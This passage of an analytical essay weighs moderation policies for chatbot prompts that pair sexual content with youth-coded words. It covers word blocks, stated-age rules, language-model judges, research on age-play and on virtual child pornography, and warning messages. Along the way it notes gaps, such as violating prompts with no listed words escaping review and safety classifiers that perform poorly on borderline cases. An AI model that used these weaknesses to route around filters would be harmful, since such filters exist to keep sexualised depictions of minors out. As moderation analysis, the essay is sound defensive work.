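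Its weakness is that readers differ on how much childlike detail is too much, so an author can't know the limit in advance. A language-model judge may hide this disagreement. Yadav's model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a sarcastic comment that only 30% of raters had called toxic. If a judge were equally confident about borderline age-play, an operator couldn't tell from its score that people would disagree.

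The fourth policy uses youth-coded words only to trigger closer review. Its supporters think "teen" is too weak as evidence to justify refusing a story, but strong enough to justify a second check that most users will never notice. False matches then matter much less, so the word list can be longer.

This policy is incomplete because the reviewer still needs a standard. The reviewer, whether a person or a language model, must either accept the stated age or judge the whole description, and will face the problems of whichever approach they use. A violating prompt with none of the listed words also gets no second check unless the operator finds it another way.

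### Evidence that the material does harm

The right value for C_m depends partly on how this material affects the people who see it. There is little evidence on this, and almost all of it concerns images.

Paul and Linz tested the effects of "barely legal" pornography in *The effects of exposure to virtual child pornography on viewer cognitions* (2008). They showed some participants explicit images of females who appeared to be minors, and showed others pornography with older-looking models. The participants then did a lexical decision task, deciding as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real words. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought a related idea to mind, and participants saw neutral, non-sexual pictures of girls before some of the words.

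After seeing a picture of a girl, participants who had viewed the "barely legal" images recognised sexual words faster than those who had viewed adult pornography. Participants responded more slowly the older the models in the pornography were. Paul and Linz concluded that the images had led viewers to associate girls with sex.

Both men and women who had seen such pornography gave lower estimates of how common and popular it is than the other participants did, although the researchers had also predicted that these viewers would overestimate both. This is weak evidence against the claim that viewing the material makes it seem normal, though a person could think it rare and still come to see it as acceptable.

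The first result shows a real effect on thought, but that is far from a crime. A faster response to a word doesn't show that the viewer found the girl arousing, approved of abuse or would act differently a week later. The participants looked at pictures, and reading a story might have a weaker effect or none. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply, so the association rests on one laboratory study.

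A year earlier, Malamuth and Huppin (2007) took a broader approach in *Drawing the Line on Virtual Child Pornography*, responding to the US Supreme Court's 2002 ruling against the ban on images that appear to show minors. They point out that the government had offered the court very little published research, and that Congress had relied mainly on the practical experience of clinicians and officials. They asked whether the wider literature could support a stronger case.

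They knew of no study specifically on the effects of virtual child pornography, so they assumed that findings about images of real children would also apply to virtual ones. This is reasonable for virtual images that viewers can't tell apart from real ones, which are the kind the government said it wanted to ban. It is much less reasonable for text, because nobody would mistake text for a photograph.

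Malamuth and Huppin also asked for whom the material is a risk, instead of looking only for an average effect. A story could have no effect on nearly all its readers and still increase the risk from a few who are already inclined to abuse children. They therefore consider treating convicted sex offenders differently from other people. A chatbot company usually can't do that, because it doesn't know who has a conviction. It has to apply one rule to all its users, and the research doesn't show how many of them are dangerous.

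Some arguments for the ban don't depend on effects of this kind. A sexual story about a real, identifiable child can humiliate that child even if no reader ever commits an offence. Some people also think that sexualising an imaginary child is wrong in itself, a view that experiments on reaction times can't test. They can accept that the causal evidence is weak and still set C_m very high.

### What over-blocking costs adults

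The harm from wrongly blocking legal content is at least as hard to measure as the harm from missed violations, and researchers have studied it less. The closest evidence comes from adults who practise age-play.

*Littles* (Tiidenberg and Paasonen, 2018) draws on interviews with eight women who take the role of a younger person, usually with a male partner in a parental role. It also uses the women's blogs and fieldwork that began in 2011. Some of the women also took other roles, including the parental one, and changed roles with different partners. Several described the appeal as comfort, trust and giving up control, and some said it helped them deal with painful experiences from their own childhoods.

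The women firmly rejected any link with paedophilia. Readers of age-play blogs often made that accusation, and the bloggers' replies became standard answers that others could reuse. One wrote that she was happy with her age and did not want to be younger. But the women did not claim that childhood was irrelevant. Several said that pretending to be innocent and the sense of breaking a taboo were part of the excitement. Critics who say that age-play eroticises the idea of childhood are therefore partly right about some of it, though defenders can reply that the women are attracted to adults.

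Survey evidence supports the second point. In an online sample of 207 men who role-play as babies or wear nappies, 40% reported arousal at the fantasy of being a baby, but only 4% reported sexual attraction to babies. The true share could be higher, since respondents have an obvious reason to deny such an attraction. But if the fantasy were simply a form of attraction to children, the two figures would probably be much closer.

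These studies tell us more about people who play the child than about their partners, and someone who writes a story from the parental character's point of view might have quite different interests. The studies also concern what people do with each other, whereas a service receives only text. They don't show how common age-play is. Hawkinson and Zamboni surveyed 1,795 men and 139 women for *Adult baby/diaper lovers*, which shows that the community is more than a handful of people, but they recruited from that community and so can't estimate what share of adults belong to it.

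Some of the women interviewed distinguished age-play, in which they pretended to be another age, from being "Little", which meant remaining themselves while a partner looked after them. So "little" and "daddy" can both appear in a sexual text in which nobody is pretending to be a child.

All the women in Tiidenberg and Paasonen's study said that blogs on Tumblr had helped them make sense of their sexuality. One had avoided the subject for years because the usual leather-and-chains imagery did not appeal to her, until she found accounts by women who did things differently. Tumblr ended its permissive approach to sexual content in December 2018. The researchers had collected their material by 2017, so it shows what these women had to lose but not how the ban affected them. They may have quickly found another site. Finding out would require a study of the same people before and after a ban.

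This suggests that C_b in the formula is larger for some users than the loss of an evening's entertainment, but not how much larger. Eight highly educated women who already wrote blogs about sex are an unusual group, and they probably valued that outlet more than most people would.

### Five prompts under the four policies

The table assumes a word list that includes "student", "school" and "teen". The first four prompts ask for sexual content.

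| Prompt | Block listed words | Accept stated adulthood | Judge the whole description | Review when a listed word appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adults playing teacher and student | Block | Allow | Allow | Review, then allow |
| A lecturer and an adult postgraduate | Block if it says "student" | Allow | Allow | Review if it says "student", then allow |
| A school setting with no ages | Block | Ask for ages | Block if it describes pupils; otherwise ask | Review, then block or ask |
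| An adult character described as childlike throughout | Block if it has a listed word | Allow | Block | Depends on the word list and the reviewer's standard |
| A sex-education question about teenagers | Block | Allow | Allow | Review, then allow |

The two policies based on meaning, accepting stated adulthood and judging the whole description, give the same answer for the roleplay, the postgraduate and the question about sex education, so a reviewer could use either for these cases. Only the word block stops, or may stop, all three. The school setting is unclear because schools employ adults, so a story set in one may contain no pupils, as with two teachers in an empty classroom.

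The childlike adult is the hard case, and people judge it differently depending on what they think the policy is for. If the purpose is to stop sexual depictions of minors, the whole description should be judged by whether a reader still pictures an adult. If the purpose is to respect the age an author chooses for an imaginary person, the stated age is enough. Someone who wants to discourage the eroticisation of childhood will object to the childlike adult and perhaps to the teacher-and-student game too, even though both players are plainly adults.

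A company might instead want to obey the law, in which case the answer depends on the country, as the Sydney conviction and the English exclusion for unbelievable pretence show. Or it might want to keep its payment provider. An outsider who checks the site may read only titles, so a word block works fairly well for keeping the provider, even if it is bad at identifying minors.

Finding people who might harm a child is a separate purpose, and none of the four policies is well designed for it. The research on age-play gives some reason to think that a single story about an adult playing a child is weak evidence of the author's interest in real children. A series of requests about actual children would be much stronger evidence, but a reviewer would have to look at the account's requests together to see it.

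Disagreements about the lecturer often have nothing to do with age. Some readers object to a sexual relationship between a person in authority and someone who depends on them. That may justify a rule about abuse of power, but the rule would also have to cover a manager and a 50-year-old employee, and youth-coded words would not help enforce it.

### Responses short of a block

So far the operator has had two choices, but it can also send a prompt for a second check. If C_r is the cost of the check and the check always gives the right answer, checking is the cheapest choice when

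C_r / C_m < *p* < 1 − C_r / C_b.

If the ratio is again 100 to 1 and a check is weighted a tenth as heavily as a wrong block, the service should allow prompts with a violation probability below 0.1%, check those between 0.1% and 90%, and block only those above 90%. Without the check, it would have blocked everything above 1%. The review range has a low and a high threshold, as in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, and need not be centered on 50%. A service with few reviewers would have to narrow this range.

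A second check also makes mistakes. In the invented two-stage filter described earlier, the language-model judge released about 94,800 permitted prompts that the classifier had flagged, along with 237 violating ones, or about 400 permitted prompts for each violating one. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked prompt, the judge is worth using. If it is more than 400 times as bad, the service would do better to block everything the classifier flags. The more weight a service gives to missed violations, the less reason it has to let a second check overrule the first.

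Cost and delay need not be a serious problem. The model Yadav tested costs about $25 per million comments and takes roughly a tenth of a second for each. Larger models cost between ten and a thousand times as much. On a set of 56 comments, Yadav could not show that 13 of 14 larger models were more accurate, though a set that small would reveal only big differences. Several models built for safety did worse. Those that answer "safe" or "unsafe", including an older version of Llama Guard, ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one only 57% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yadav explains that developers train these models to recognise clear violations, whereas many of the comments were borderline. Youth-coded prompts that reach a second check will tend to be borderline too, so an operator shouldn't assume that a safety model is suitable for checking them.

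A service can also decline only the sexual element. If a user asks for a love story set at a school and gives no ages, the model can write the romance and leave out the sex. Someone who wanted sexual content about a minor gets none, while an honest author loses one scene and may add a detail that makes the characters' ages clear. Because this harms honest users less than a full refusal, it makes sense at a lower probability of a violation. If a missed violation is weighted as 100 times worse than a wrongful block, and omitting the scene does a third of the harm of a block, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.3%. Partial refusal works poorly for questions about sex education because the sexual element is what the user is asking about.

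Warnings are milder still. In the trial with a fake "barely legal" site described earlier, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, found that 27% of the men who saw no warning turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one of four warnings, about harm to viewers, harm to the performers, police tracking or possible illegality. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime prevention, rates such messages effective. In a related trial it describes, a fake site asked men to upload sexual pictures of women, and a warning cut the share who tried to go further from 60% to 43%.

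Warnings may not need threats to deter users. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, randomly assigned 474 men to no warning, a deterrent message or one of two messages with a therapeutic theme. Three-quarters of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw a message. A chatbot could therefore offer confidential help without mentioning the police, and some users would probably still stop.

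The "barely legal" site advertised content featuring adults, so an operator that permits such content should count each man who turned back at the warning as a case of over-blocking. The case is mild because a warning, unlike a refusal, lets anyone continue.

The main drawback of review is the loss of privacy. In the 2021 trial, the researchers recorded the IP addresses of men who did not know that they were taking part. A service that logs every flagged prompt does something similar on a larger scale. At a precision of 3.6%, nearly every entry in the log would be a permitted prompt that linked an account to a suspicion of interest in child abuse. A leak, or a careless reply to a police request, could do far more harm than the original block would have done. Automated checks reduce this risk, but don't remove it, if the service deletes the record of every prompt that passes. People who write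 about their own abuse may also object to having their story flagged as suspect, even by a machine.

Human review intrudes more on privacy, as players of AI Dungeon complained in 2021, and it usually takes longer. A user can wait a second for a chatbot's reply, but not until the next morning. An operator can block each prompt sent for review until someone has read it, which temporarily blocks legal prompts too, or allow the prompt and have someone read it afterwards, which lets a violating reply through before anyone has seen it.

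A ban or a report to the authorities needs a separate calculation. Refusing the prompt already prevents the text, so the remaining risk is that the same person will do something worse. But an innocent person who is wrongly reported can lose their job or contact with their children. If a wrongful report and a missed one were equally harmful, the threshold for reporting would be 50%, far above the 2% chance of a violation at which a service may be right to block a prompt.
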